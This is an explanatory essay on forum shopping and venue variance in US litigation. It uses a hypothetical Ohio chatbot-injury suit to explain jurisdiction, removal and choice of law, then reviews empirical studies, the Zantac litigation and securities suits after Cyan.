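# Venue variance and forum shopping in AI liability litigation

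## Which courts can hear a lawsuit over harm done by an AI system?

Forum shopping means choosing a court because it is likely to give a better result. Plaintiffs do it when they decide where to file, and defendants do it when they try to move a case. It helps only when there is venue variance, meaning that part of a case's outcome depends on the court or judge rather than the facts. Both have long been familiar in American law from suits over drugs, asbestos and securities. They now matter for artificial intelligence because people who blame a chatbot or another AI system for an injury or death have begun to sue the companies that make these systems, mostly under state law.

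State and federal courts can both hear such lawsuits. Each of the fifty states has its own trial courts and juries, and its own law of negligence (liability for failing to take reasonable care) and strict liability (liability for a defective product regardless of how much care the maker took). There are also 94 federal district courts, which mainly hear disputes under federal law but also hear some state-law claims. A company with customers nationwide can be sued in many of these courts, but not all.

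Suppose a user in Ohio is seriously injured after months of conversations with a chatbot made by a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco. The user's family wants to sue for negligence and for a defective product. The family has these options, leaving aside any clause in the terms of service that requires arbitration or names a court.

| State | Why its courts have power over the company | Can the company move a state-court suit to federal court? |
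|---|---|---|
| Ohio | The company serves Ohio users, and the injury happened there to an Ohio resident | Yes |
| California | Headquarters | Usually not |
| Delaware | State of incorporation | Usually not, though a quick company may manage it |
| Pennsylvania | Only if the company has registered to do business there | Yes |
| Most other states, such as Texas | No power: nothing connects the injury to the state | Does not arise |

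In Ohio, California and Delaware, the family can also file directly in federal court. That makes seven possible courts for one injury, not counting the separate counties within each state.

### Power over the company

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant, before it can decide a claim. The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment limits that power, and Justice Elena Kagan set out the current limits in the Supreme Court's *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). A state has general jurisdiction over a company that is "at home" there, which for a corporation normally means the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. Courts in those states can hear any claim against the company, wherever the events took place. For example, a company incorporated in Delaware with its principal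 place of business in California can be sued in either state over something that happened entirely in Ohio.

In any other state, the family must show that the court has specific jurisdiction over the company. The company must have deliberately directed its activities at the state, for instance by selling to people there, and the family's claim must "arise out of or relate to" those activities. Most of the recent disputes have been about how close that connection has to be.

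In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Ct. of CA* (2017), more than 600 people, most of them not Californians, had sued the maker of the blood thinner Plavix together in a California state court. The company sold Plavix in California and was already defending identical claims by residents, but the non-residents had not bought the drug, taken it or fallen ill there. California's supreme court had allowed their claims on a sliding scale, with the company's heavy business in the state making up for the weak link to these plaintiffs. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach by a vote of eight to one. *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Superior Court of California*, from the drug-law institute FDLI, quotes the majority's description of the approach as "a loose and spurious form of general jurisdiction."

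This is why the Ohio family cannot sue in Texas, however many Texans use the chatbot. Kagan later gave almost the same example in *Ford*: a California court could not hear an Ohio driver's claim against Ford over an Ohio accident in a car bought in Ohio. Unlike Ford, the chatbot company is at home in California.

Ford had argued for a much stricter limit, under which a court outside its home states had power only if Ford's conduct in that state had caused the claim. Markkaya Gullett died near her home in Montana when the tread came off a tire on her Explorer. Adam Bandemer suffered brain damage in Minnesota when the air bag in a friend's Crown Victoria failed to open. Ford had designed the cars in Michigan, built them in Kentucky and Canada, and first sold them in Washington and North Dakota. All eight justices who took part ruled against Ford. Justice Kagan wrote that a claim can "relate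 to" a company's conduct in a state without being caused by it. Ford advertised, sold and serviced both models through 36 dealerships in Montana and 84 in Minnesota, and that was enough once a resident was injured there.

On its face this covers the Ohio family, but Kagan expressly left internet transactions undecided. Her footnote describes a retired man in Maine who carves decoys and sells them through a website, and she declined to say whether he could be sued in any state where a decoy did harm. A chatbot company that advertises in Ohio and bills thousands of Ohio subscribers every month looks far more like Ford than like the decoy carver. Still, it may have no office, dealer or employee in the state, and it could argue that it offers Ohioans exactly what it offers everyone. A large developer would probably lose that argument, but a small one with a handful of Ohio users might win it.

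Pennsylvania is on the list because its law treats a company that registers to do business in the state as having consented to be sued there on any claim. Robert Mallory, a Virginian, relied on that law to sue his former employer, the railroad Norfolk Southern, over workplace injuries that he said he suffered in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the law does not violate due process, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explained in *Supreme Court Holds That Due Process Permits A State To Require Registered* (2023).

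The victory may not last. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but wrote separately that the Pennsylvania law might still violate the dormant Commerce Clause, the implied constitutional ban on state laws that unduly burden interstate trade, according to TLB's *Supreme Court Decides Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023). Gibson Dunn counted a majority of the justices with doubts about whether other constitutional limits apply. Legal reporter Amy Howe wrote in *Court upholds state corporate registration law in major personal jurisdiction case* that more states might instead pass such laws. Georgia's courts already read their own registration law this way. If several more states did the same, the Ohio family would have more courts to choose from, even if the company changed nothing.

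### State court or federal court

Federal courts can hear the family's state-law claims through diversity jurisdiction. The U.S. Code's *Diversity of citizenship; amount in controversy; costs* requires that the two sides be citizens of different states and that more than $75,000 be at stake. A corporation is a citizen of both the state where it incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. In *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court defined that place as where the executives work, not where most of the operations are, as the law firm Troutman describes in *Supreme Court Issues Ruling Determining a Corporation’s “Principal Place of Business”*. A chatbot company run from San Francisco is therefore a citizen of California, wherever its users and data centers are.

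A relative who sues for a child or for a dead person's estate takes on the citizenship of the child or the dead person, so appointing an aunt in California to sue would not affect diversity. The family's side has Ohio citizenship and the other side has Delaware and California citizenship, so the parties are diverse.

However, the American Bar Association's *Federal Removal More Difficult in Actions Brought by State Attorneys General* explains that, outside class actions, the law requires complete diversity, meaning that no plaintiff may share a state with any defendant. If the family also has a real claim against an Ohio clinic that recommended the chatbot, there is no diversity jurisdiction. A limited liability company takes the citizenship of its owners, so the drug maker GSK (2016), in a brief to the Supreme Court, traced its own citizenship through its sole member, a corporation with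 its principal place of business in Delaware. A developer that operates through such a company may therefore be a citizen of a different state from the one where it has its office.

In federal court, the family must also sue in the right district, known as the venue. The U.S. Code's *Venue generally* allows a suit in a district where a substantial part of the events took place, which here is the Ohio district where the user lived and used the AI system, or in a district where the defendant "resides". This company resides in the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco. Los Angeles is in a separate district, where the company resides only if its contacts with that district would support jurisdiction on their own.

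If the family files in state court, the company can often move the case to the federal court for the same place. This transfer is called removal, and the usual deadline is 30 days after service, the formal delivery of the lawsuit. A family that sues only this company in an Ohio county court will probably end up before a federal judge in Ohio.

The main exception is the home-state defendant rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Removal of civil actions*, nobody can remove a case on diversity grounds alone if any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff filed. *Snap Removal*, from the law firm Hunton, explains that a company does not need protection from the courts of its own state, where any home-court advantage would hurt the plaintiff. If the Ohio family wants a state judge and jury and has no Ohio defendant to add, it would therefore do better to file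 in San Francisco than at home.

Because the rule includes the words "and served," a company that watches court dockets can remove a new case before the plaintiff has served the company, a move lawyers call snap removal. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to allow the tactic in *Gentile v. Biogen Idec* (2013). The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, later approved it in *Encompass Insurance v. Stone Mansion*, as Thomson Reuters' *Procedure for removal* (2023) records. Delaware's state courts are therefore a less secure choice for the family than the rule suggests.

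Different rules apply to large groups of plaintiffs. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 lets defendants move most class actions worth more than $5 million to federal court, even from courts in their home state, if at least one class member and one defendant come from different states. The act similarly covers a "mass action", in which 100 or more people propose to try their money claims together. It excludes claims coordinated only for the stages before trial, so lawyers with several hundred injured clients who want to stay in state court have good reason not to propose a joint trial.

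It is much harder to move a case out of state court when the plaintiff is a state. Suppose Ohio's attorney general sues the chatbot company in an Ohio state court under Ohio's consumer protection law. Diversity jurisdiction requires citizens on both sides, and a state is not a citizen of any state. Companies have therefore tried to remove such suits to federal court as mass actions. When Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, sued makers of liquid crystal display panels in state court over price fixing, he sought restitution for the state and its people. The defendants removed the case, arguing that the real plaintiffs were the many Mississippians who had bought the panels.

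In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the mass-action provision does not apply when the state is the only named plaintiff, according to a summary by NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *Supreme Court Holds That State AG Actions are Not “Mass Actions”* (2014) that the ruling ended a split among the federal appeals courts, and it told businesses to expect to defend such suits in state court. The case stays where the attorney general filed it unless the company finds a federal issue in the state's own claims or fits one of a few special statutes. If a family and the state each sued over the same chatbot in the same Ohio courthouse, only the family's case would move to federal court.

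### Which state's law applies

A court in one state may apply another state's law. Every state has choice-of-law rules for disputes that involve more than one state, and in *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941) the Supreme Court told federal courts in diversity cases to use the rules of the state where they sit. A federal judge in Cleveland, for example, begins with Ohio's choice-of-law rules.

Godshall's *Direct Filing in Multidistrict Litigation* illustrates this with a Texan who received a medical implant in Oklahoma, made in California by a company with its corporate home in Delaware. Nobody can say in advance which state's law will apply, only that Texas rules will decide the question if she files in Texas. In another example, a patient from Louisiana prefers to file in New Jersey, the manufacturer's home, because New Jersey allows two years to sue.

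Ohio's choice-of-law rules presume that the law of the place of injury applies, so an Ohio court would very likely apply Ohio law to the Ohio family's case. A California court would consider whether the two states' laws truly conflict, whether each state has an interest in applying its own, and which state's interests would suffer more if its law were not applied. The choice can greatly affect the size of an award, because Ohio caps damages for pain and suffering in most injury cases and California has no general cap. Filing in San Francisco would let the family argue for California law but would not guarantee that the court applies it. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), California's supreme court applied Oklahoma law to a man's exposure to asbestos in Oklahoma, although he had since moved to California.

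Transferring a case to a more convenient federal court does not change which state's law applies. In *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), the Supreme Court held that when a defendant wins such a transfer, the new judge must apply the state law that the first court would have applied. *Ferens v. John Deere* (1990) extended this rule to transfers that the plaintiff requests. So if the family files in federal court in Ohio and the company gets the case transferred to San Francisco, the judge there must start from Ohio's rules. If the family had filed in San Francisco, the same judge would have started from California's rules.

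On questions of federal law, by contrast, a judge who receives a transferred case generally follows the interpretation of the judge's own circuit. This matters for defenses such as preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

### What changes when the court changes

Venue variance has four sources, including substantive law and procedure. Substantive law determines what counts as a wrong and how much a plaintiff can recover. It covers whether software is a "product" for strict liability, how long the plaintiff has to sue, and whether damages are capped. Procedure determines how the case is litigated, including how many internal company documents the plaintiff can demand and how many jurors must agree. A federal civil jury normally has to be unanimous, while nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case in a California state court.

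The outcome can also depend on the judge, because the law leaves some rulings to the judge's discretion. In a chatbot case, the most important of these may be whether expert testimony that the conversations caused the injury is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The jury pool matters too, because jurors assign fault and set damages. Jurors in San Francisco and rural Ohio may view the same conversation logs quite differently.

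Changing courts can change the substantive law, the procedure, the judge and the jury pool, but not every move changes all four. Removing a case from an Ohio county court to the nearby federal court keeps the same substantive law, because of *Klaxon*, but brings different procedure, a new judge and usually a wider jury pool. Choosing between state court in Ohio and state court in San Francisco can change all four. Two federal judges in the same courthouse apply the same law and procedure and draw from the same jury pool, so if similar cases come out differently before them, the judges' discretion is the likely explanation.

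When many plaintiffs file similar suits, the court system may override an individual plaintiff's choice of judge. Multidistrict litigation (MDL) sends federal cases that share factual questions to one judge for the stages before trial. Under the U.S. Code's *Multidistrict litigation*, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (JPML) orders the transfer and assigns the judge. The panel has seven federal judges, four of whom must agree. Any case not resolved before trial goes back to its original district to be tried.

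California's equivalent of an MDL for state cases in different counties is the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), which its courts are using for suits over ChatGPT. As the Judicial Council of California explains in *Civil Case Coordination*, a motion judge decides whether to combine the cases, and the state's Chief Justice then assigns a trial judge, who can schedule trials anywhere in the state. An MDL judge's authority ends before trial, but the California standard in Public.law's *Code of Civil Procedure section 404.1* provides for one judge "for all purposes". A petition that uses this wording to coordinate the claims of 100 or more plaintiffs, instead of asking for coordination only before trial, may look like a proposal for a joint trial and allow the company to move the cases to federal court.

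### Abuse, or the use of a choice the law grants?

Companies that are sued tend to call forum shopping an abuse. GSK told the Supreme Court in the Plavix case that plaintiffs' lawyers in drug litigation pick a favorable court first, regardless of where their clients live or received the prescription. WLF's *State of Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics Corp* (2013), from a legal group that sides with business, warned that leaving attorney general suits in state court would help plaintiffs' lawyers "game the system". Both had an interest in the outcome, but Justice Kagan raised a similar concern while ruling against a manufacturer. She described the out-of-state Plavix plaintiffs as forum shoppers who sued in California because they thought it friendly, though their cases had no tie to the state. She also wrote that limits on jurisdiction protect other states, whose courts may have a better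 claim to the dispute.

Defenders of forum shopping point out that Congress listed several proper districts for a federal suit and gave defendants a right of removal with exceptions that favor plaintiffs. They argue that a lawyer who ignored the differences between the available courts would serve the client badly. Godshall takes a similar view and criticizes judges who disregard the plaintiff's choice. Many MDL courts let plaintiffs file directly with the MDL judge and name on a form the home court they would otherwise have used. Godshall found that most judges then ignored the form and treated the place of injury as the home court, which can change the governing law. Defendants also shop for courts. They use snap removal to get quickly to the court they prefer, and in the Mississippi case the panel makers wanted a federal judge as much as Hood wanted a state one.

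The two views differ less in the Ohio family's case than their language suggests. Ohio has an obvious tie to the dispute, and so does California, where the company has its headquarters, even if the family's real reason for suing there is to keep a state jury. The views conflict over Pennsylvania. If the company has registered there, five justices would let the suit go ahead, even though the family's only reason to file there would be that it expected to do better.

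## How much does the choice of court change the result in mass injury cases?

Plaintiffs' lawyers routinely file where they expect judges and juries to treat their clients better, and companies spend heavily to undo those choices, so both sides evidently believe that the court matters. The effect is hard to measure because nobody tries the same case in two places. Researchers have instead studied the closest available comparisons, such as cases that change courts partway through, or lawsuits that thousands of people file over one drug in several states.

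### Cases that change courts

In *Simplifying the Choice of Forum* (1997), Clermont and Eisenberg drew on three million federal civil cases. They found that plaintiffs won 58 percent of the judgments in cases that stayed in the district where they began, but only 29 percent in cases that a judge had transferred to another district.

Much of that gap has nothing to do with the court, as the two professors warned from the start. About 32 percent of the judgments in untransferred cases were default judgments, which a plaintiff usually wins because the defendant never answers the suit. In transferred cases the figure was about 4 percent, since a defendant that argues over location has already decided to fight. The law professor David Steinberg, in an article also called *Simplifying the Choice of Forum* (1997), thought this explained nearly all of the gap, because the 28-point difference in default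 rates almost matches the 29-point difference in win rates.

Excluding default judgments, plaintiffs won about 12 percentage points more often in untransferred cases than in transferred ones. Of every 100 judgments in untransferred cases, plaintiffs won 58, including 32 by default. Without the defaults, they won 26 of the remaining 68, or 38 percent. The same calculation for transferred cases gives 25 wins out of 96, or 26 percent.

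Clermont and Eisenberg also used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding other recorded differences constant. They found that a transfer cut a plaintiff's chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent, and to 38 percent in diversity cases, the kind the Ohio family would bring. They found almost the same drop, from 50 to 39 percent, when cases were removed from state to federal court.

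State law probably explains little of this, because neither removal nor a transfer for convenience normally changes which state's law applies. The result could change more for a plaintiff who also gains or loses a favorable state law.

The estimate could also be too low because it compares only judgments, and some plaintiffs apparently give up after a transfer. Among the cases that ended, 64 percent of the transferred ones were dismissed without a judgment, compared with 53 percent of the others.

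The estimate could also be too high for an ordinary case. Parties asked for a transfer in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and judges normally defer to the plaintiff's choice, so the transferred cases are those where location mattered most. Clermont and Eisenberg wrote that most plaintiffs choose a basically fair court. Transferred cases also include a huge volume of prisoners' suits, according to *Transferred Justice* (2016), which is based on roughly 15,500 later federal transfers. Those suits have little in common with a claim over a drug or a chatbot.

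Steinberg also objected that a lower win rate after a transfer shows only that the defendant got the court it wanted. Clermont and Eisenberg answered that a defendant must persuade a judge that the other court is much better, so the result there is probably more accurate. Win rates cannot settle this, because nobody knows how many of the plaintiffs deserved to win.

### Why raw win rates mislead

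Suppose a friendly court adds ten percentage points to every plaintiff's chance of winning. Strong cases win 70 percent of the time in an ordinary court and 80 percent in the friendly one, while weak cases win 20 percent and 30 percent. Each court decides 100 cases. The observed gap between the two courts' win rates depends on how lawyers have sorted strong and weak cases between them.

| Friendly court's cases | Ordinary court's cases | Friendly win rate | Ordinary win rate | Apparent effect |
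|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 strong, 50 weak | 50 strong, 50 weak | 55% | 45% | +10 points |
| 20 strong, 80 weak | 80 strong, 20 weak | 40% | 60% | −20 points |
| 80 strong, 20 weak | 20 strong, 80 weak | 70% | 30% | +40 points |

The court's true influence is ten points in every row, but selection effects distort the results in the second and third. In the second row, lawyers have sent most of the weak cases to the friendly court, perhaps because those cases are not worth filing anywhere else, so the court looks hostile to plaintiffs. In the third row, lawyers have taken the best cases to the friendly court because they will bring the most money there, so its influence looks like forty points.

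Settlements also make the effect of the court harder to measure. A company that faces a plaintiff-friendly court will pay more to settle a strong claim, and the cases left for trial are mostly those on which the two sides disagree. The win rate at trial can then look ordinary even though settlements are much larger.

Clermont and Eisenberg's regression adjusts for selection only to the extent that court records describe the differences between cases. The records do not show how strong a plaintiff's evidence was, so no regression based on them can adjust for it.

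### Philadelphia and elected judges

Philadelphia handles mass injury cases in its Complex Litigation Center, whose docket has included asbestos, hormone therapy and prescription drug cases. Critics object that the center has combined asbestos cases and used reverse bifurcation, in which damages are decided before liability.

Two studies of the center come from the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that generally favors free markets and limited regulation. *Further Empirical Evidence on Forum Shopping in Philadelphia Civil Courts* is the author's summary of the first study, which the group supported. The study used public data from Pennsylvania's court administration to compare trends in new and pending civil cases in Philadelphia with those in the state's other counties, in federal court and in a national sample of state courts.

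The comparison with other Pennsylvania counties is the most useful of these because it holds state law constant. But caseload trends can show only whether Philadelphia attracts more than its share of suits. Lawyers might file there because juries are generous, because the judges know drug cases well, or because a drug company has its offices nearby. Filing counts can't distinguish these reasons or show whether the same plaintiff would recover more in Philadelphia than in Pittsburgh. The sponsor's outlook is a reason to check the choice of comparison groups, which anyone can do because the data are public.

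The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok came closer to isolating the judge's effect in *The Effect of Electoral Institutions on Tort Awards* (2002). They reasoned that judges who run in partisan elections benefit from large awards against out-of-state companies because injured plaintiffs, unlike the companies, vote in the state. After adjusting for injuries, incomes and poverty, they found larger awards against such companies in states with partisan elections.

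To check whether those states simply have more generous injury law, Helland and Tabarrok looked at diversity cases in federal court, where appointed judges apply the same state's law. They concluded that the elections, not the law, accounted for the difference. This design is better than counting filings, but it is still subject to selection bias. Diversity cases reach federal court because a plaintiff files there or a defendant removes them, and that choice may depend on how much the case is worth. Award data also leave out plaintiffs who lost or settled.

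### Courts that compete for cases

These studies treat courts as fixed options that lawyers choose among, but Klerman and Reilly (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that some judges change how they run cases to attract more of them. These judges may want prestige, business for the town from visiting lawyers, or help with re-election. Because the plaintiff usually picks the court, a judge who wants more cases has to please plaintiffs. Even if most judges don't want more cases, the few who do can have a large effect because plaintiffs file there.

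The federal court for the Eastern District of Texas, which has no major city or technology firm, received 13 percent of the country's patent suits in 2007, 28 percent in 2014 and 44 percent in the first half of 2015. At the time, a patent holder could sue a company with nationwide sales in almost any district.

Klerman and Reilly attribute this growth to the judges' procedures. One concerned summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the facts are not in real dispute. Defendants ask for it more often than patent holders do. In the Eastern District, parties needed permission to ask for it in patent cases but not in other cases. Summary judgment ended 0.8 percent of the patent cases resolved there, compared with 3.7 percent elsewhere. Patent holders won 72 percent of jury trials in the district, compared with 61 percent nationally.

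Plaintiffs could also influence which judge they got by selecting a courthouse from a drop-down menu in the electronic filing system. In 2006, a plaintiff who picked Marshall had a 70 percent chance of getting Judge John Ward, who told a newspaper that year, "I sought out patent cases."

The percentages are unadjusted and subject to every selection problem described above. The shift in filings after Ward retired in 2011 is better evidence. New patent suits moved overwhelmingly to Judge Leonard Davis in Tyler, and later to Judge Rodney Gilstrap, once he had joined the court and won patent lawyers' confidence. The Marshall jury pool had not changed, so it is hard to explain the shift by jurors' attitudes alone.

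Some scholars give other reasons for the district's popularity, including a short backlog, jurors who respect property rights, and judges who disliked summary judgment in general. Klerman and Reilly reply that the permission rule applied only to patent cases. They concede that each practice might have an innocent explanation on its own, but rely on the practices' combined effect.

Another objection is that forum selling might be good, because if most courts favor defendants, competition for plaintiffs could correct the bias. Klerman and Reilly answer that most commentators think patent law is already too strong, so a court that favors patent holders makes things worse. That answer works for patents but is much weaker for injuries from a new product, where there is no similar agreement that the law is too generous to victims.

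Forum selling can also harm people outside the dispute, because the cases it attracts make a court busier. *Forum Crowding*, an article in the *California Law Review*, cites Bert Huang's study of federal appeals courts that received a sudden surge of agency appeals. As their workload grew, the judges became more likely to affirm lower-court decisions in unrelated cases.

Klerman and Reilly's state court example is Madison County, Illinois, near St. Louis, which they call a "magnet jurisdiction" for class actions and mass injury suits. Re-election is a motive only for elected state judges like those in Madison County, because federal judges serve for life.

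Klerman and Reilly propose giving plaintiffs fewer courts to choose from, and the law has moved that way. The Class Action Fairness Act and *Bristol-Myers Squibb* both made it harder to gather cases from around the country in a county like Madison. *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017) narrowed the choice in patent cases, and the share filed in the Eastern District of Texas fell. A company's home states are now the main places where one court can still collect injury claims from the whole country.

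### The Zantac litigation

The litigation over the heartburn drug Zantac is close to an experiment on venue variance. Tens of thousands of people with cancer sued its makers in several courts, all on the theory that its active ingredient, ranitidine, can break down into NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The courts disagreed about whether the plaintiffs' scientific experts could testify. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, briefly looked like a favorable venue for plaintiffs.

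The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Zantac* (2025) describes how the suits began. In 2019 the online pharmacy Valisure reported more than three million nanograms of NDMA in a tablet. The Food and Drug Administration's daily limit, set for another class of drugs, was 96 nanograms. Valisure had heated the pills to 266 degrees Fahrenheit, and the agency's own tests found far less NDMA. Some pills still exceeded the limit, and in April 2020 the agency asked manufacturers to withdraw the drug.

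The federal suits became an MDL before Judge Robin Rosenberg in West Palm Beach, Florida. The plaintiffs first blamed the drug for ten types of cancer, then dropped five. In December 2022 Rosenberg excluded all the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, meaning whether the drug can cause the disease in anyone. She ruled that the experts had to identify a range of doses at which ranitidine causes cancer and base their opinions on ranitidine itself, but they had relied largely on studies of NDMA in processed meat and in the air of rubber factories. The plaintiffs could not prove their case without experts, so Rosenberg threw out more than 50,000 suits, according to Insurance Journal's *Zantac Suits Tossed by Delaware Judge for Flawed Cancer Link* (2026).

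A few months before that ruling, nearly 75,000 people had sued in Delaware's Superior Court, the state's main trial court. Their lawyers hired new experts, and in May 2024 Judge Vivian Medinilla let them testify. She held that experts could rely on studies of NDMA and did not have to name a threshold dose. She read Delaware's rule as having a "liberal thrust" in favor of expert testimony, and she left the jury to weigh the companies' criticisms of the experts' methods.

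The companies asked for an immediate appeal. In a filing that GSK has posted, they warned that a more permissive standard would make Delaware a favorite destination for mass injury suits because so many companies are incorporated there. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted that some news outlets were asking whether that would happen.

#### Legal standard and discretion

Medinilla applied Delaware's evidence rule and Rosenberg applied the federal one, but the two rules have nearly the same wording. Both follow *Daubert* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that made trial judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. The phrase "liberal thrust" comes from *Daubert*, which used it to contrast the federal rules with an older test that admitted only generally accepted methods. The judges disagreed about how much a plaintiff must prove before a jury can hear the expert, and about whether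 that proof must concern the pill or the chemical in it.

In July 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Medinilla on both points. A plaintiff must show that an expert more likely than not used sufficient data and a reliable method, with no presumption in the expert's favor. An expert who relies on studies of NDMA must also show that the people studied had exposure comparable to that of Zantac users. The court drew on a 2023 amendment to the federal rule, which was meant to stop judges from leaving such questions to juries.

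Appeals courts decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge, but they overturn a judge's ruling on particular evidence only if it was arbitrary. Medinilla had stated a legal standard, so the justices could correct it directly. If she had stated the stricter test and then found these experts reliable enough, the companies would have had a much harder appeal.

The defendants were also fortunate to get an appeal before trial. Medinilla had refused to certify it, and the Supreme Court seldom reviews evidence rulings at that stage, but it took the appeal because so many claims depended on the answer. Klerman and Reilly make a similar point about Texas, where limits on appeals shielded most of the judges' procedural choices from review.

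The judge's discretion mattered more afterwards. The plaintiffs asked to submit new expert reports that would meet the standard. Judge Francis Jones, who took over when Medinilla retired, refused in December 2025. He reasoned that the federal ruling had already shown the lawyers what was wrong with this kind of evidence. A judge who allowed the new reports would have kept the litigation going for at least one more round.

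In *In re Zantac* (2026), Judge Jones of the Delaware Superior Court dismissed every case filed before his December ruling. The plaintiffs argued that the ruling covered only a few bellwether cases, but Jones found that their lawyers had agreed to orders binding all plaintiffs. King & Spalding (2026), which represents the Zantac maker Boehringer Ingelheim, puts the number of dismissed cases at more than 40,000. People who sued later can still offer new evidence.

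Delaware now looks less favorable for injury suits that depend on contested science. In *Setting the Standard*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden, Garcia and Tanner (2026) expect Superior Court judges to exclude more experts, but they expect little change in the Court of Chancery, which has no juries.

#### How good an experiment?

The plaintiffs in the two courts differed. According to the companies' brief to the Delaware Supreme Court, almost 80 percent of the Delaware plaintiffs had first registered their claims in the federal MDL, and almost 90 percent had one of the five cancers that the MDL lawyers had dropped. The weaker claims had gone to Delaware, as in the second row of the table. This makes Medinilla's ruling more striking, since she admitted testimony on cancers for which the federal plaintiffs had not offered experts. But she was also judging different experts, so the difference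 between the rulings was not entirely due to the judge.

The settlements are harder to interpret. Later in 2024, while Medinilla's ruling still stood, GSK agreed to pay more than $2 billion to settle what it said were over 90 percent of its pending cases. Sanofi also settled most of its state-court cases, and says it did so to avoid the expense and distraction of litigation. Delaware plaintiffs who had not settled with a company by April 2026 got nothing from it, even though they were in the same court and had the same evidence as those who had. Some of the settlement money probably reflects Medinilla's ruling, but GSK was also settling cases in other states, and no public figure separates the Delaware money from the rest.

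Insurance Journal reported that state judges in California and Illinois also let similar evidence go to trial. Illinois still uses the older general acceptance test, so both the law and the judge differ there. But Boehringer counts nine jury trials in which plaintiffs failed to prove their case against it. Letting the experts testify seems to have helped plaintiffs more in settlement talks than in front of juries.

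Other courts were still hearing cases over the drug in 2026. King & Spalding reported that a Florida state appeals court affirmed a judgment for the makers in July. Philadelphia's program covers more than 500 cases, all before one judge, according to Law360's *Judge Again Declines Recusal Over Wife's Blank Rome Ties*.

Rosenberg's ruling was also under appeal. Courthouse News reported that at the October 2025 argument, Judge Adalberto Jordan of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, suggested that some of her criticisms were better left to a jury. The appeal was still undecided in April 2026.

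Appeals courts can reverse rulings that exclude experts. In July 2026 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, restored four experts in suits claiming that acetaminophen taken in pregnancy causes autism or ADHD, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Vacates Expert Exclusions, Restores Suits In Acetaminophen-Autism MDL* (2026). Two weeks later the Eleventh Circuit (2026) upheld the exclusion of experts in suits that blame Lockheed for contaminating an area. The rulings do not contradict each other, because the science in the two disputes is different, but the location of an MDL determines which appeals court reviews the judge's rulings.

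### How large is the effect?

For a single lawsuit, the best available estimate is still Clermont and Eisenberg's finding that a plaintiff's chance of winning falls 10 to 12 percentage points from even odds when the case leaves the court the plaintiff chose. It comes from federal cases decided before 1995, few of which are likely to have resembled a modern mass injury suit. It also doesn't measure how much plaintiffs win. Helland and Tabarrok did study amounts, but only for plaintiffs who won an award. The Philadelphia comparisons and the Texas filing figures are evidence that lawyers prefer certain courts, but not that choosing those courts improves results.

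A figure of 10 points also describes mass litigation poorly, because tens of thousands of claims survive or fail together when one judge decides whether any expert can testify. The choice of court can then determine whether the claims are worth anything, as it did for the Delaware plaintiffs who had not yet settled.

Zantac is well known because the courts disagreed, so it can't show how often courts reach different results. A drug on which every court agreed would attract much less attention. A fair estimate would need a list of products litigated in several courts at once, chosen without regard to whether the judges agreed. It would also need settlement amounts, which the choice of court probably affects most but which companies often keep confidential.

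## What happened when investors could choose between state and federal court?

Investors can often sue under the same federal statute in either state or federal court, so their suits show the effect of changing courts while the substantive law stays the same. After 2018, they had this choice almost anywhere in the country, and companies could not move the cases to federal court. Investors quickly filed many more suits in state court, but within about two years companies had found a way to keep most of these suits out.

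### From the 1995 Act to *Cyan*

The rush was part of a cycle that began with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Large accounting firms and Silicon Valley executives had pressed Congress to curb suits they saw as a nuisance, according to *Do Differences in Pleading Standards Cause Forum Shopping in Securities Class Actions?* (Cox, Thomas and Bai, 2009). The Act requires investors who allege fraud to state facts that create a "strong inference" of the necessary intent. They must do so before seeing the company's files, because the Act bars discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, while a motion to dismiss is pending. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a suit because the alleged facts, even if true, would not make a valid claim.

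The Act also required judges to presume that the investor with the largest loss should lead the case, which stopped lawyers from racing to file first to control it. The share of suits dismissed roughly doubled, from 20 percent of those filed in 1991–1995 to 40 percent of those filed in 1998–2003.

Congress concluded that lawyers were avoiding these rules by suing in state court. In 1998 it passed the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, which barred most large securities class actions based on state law. State courts had always had the power to hear class actions under a federal statute, the Securities Act of 1933, and the new act's wording left it unclear whether they still did.

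Most of those cases rely on Section 11 of the 1933 Act, which lets people who bought shares in a public offering recover their losses if the company's registration statement, the disclosure document for the offering, was materially false or incomplete. These investors do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

Judges disagreed about whether companies could remove Section 11 suits to federal court. Judges in California usually sent the suits back to state court, while those in New York kept them. In *Cyan v. Beaver County Employees Retirement Fund* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that state courts could hear the suits and that companies could not remove them. Klausner, Hegland and colleagues argue in *State Section 11 Litigation in the Post-Cyan Environment (Despite Sciabacucchi)* (2020) that Congress intended the opposite in 1998 but failed to write it into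 the law.

### What investors gained in state court

State courts offered investors easier rules at the start of a case. A federal complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. California requires only a statement of the facts in "ordinary and concise language", and New York's standard falls between the two. State judges also generally let discovery begin before they rule on a motion to dismiss, so a company may have to pay for discovery even if it wins.

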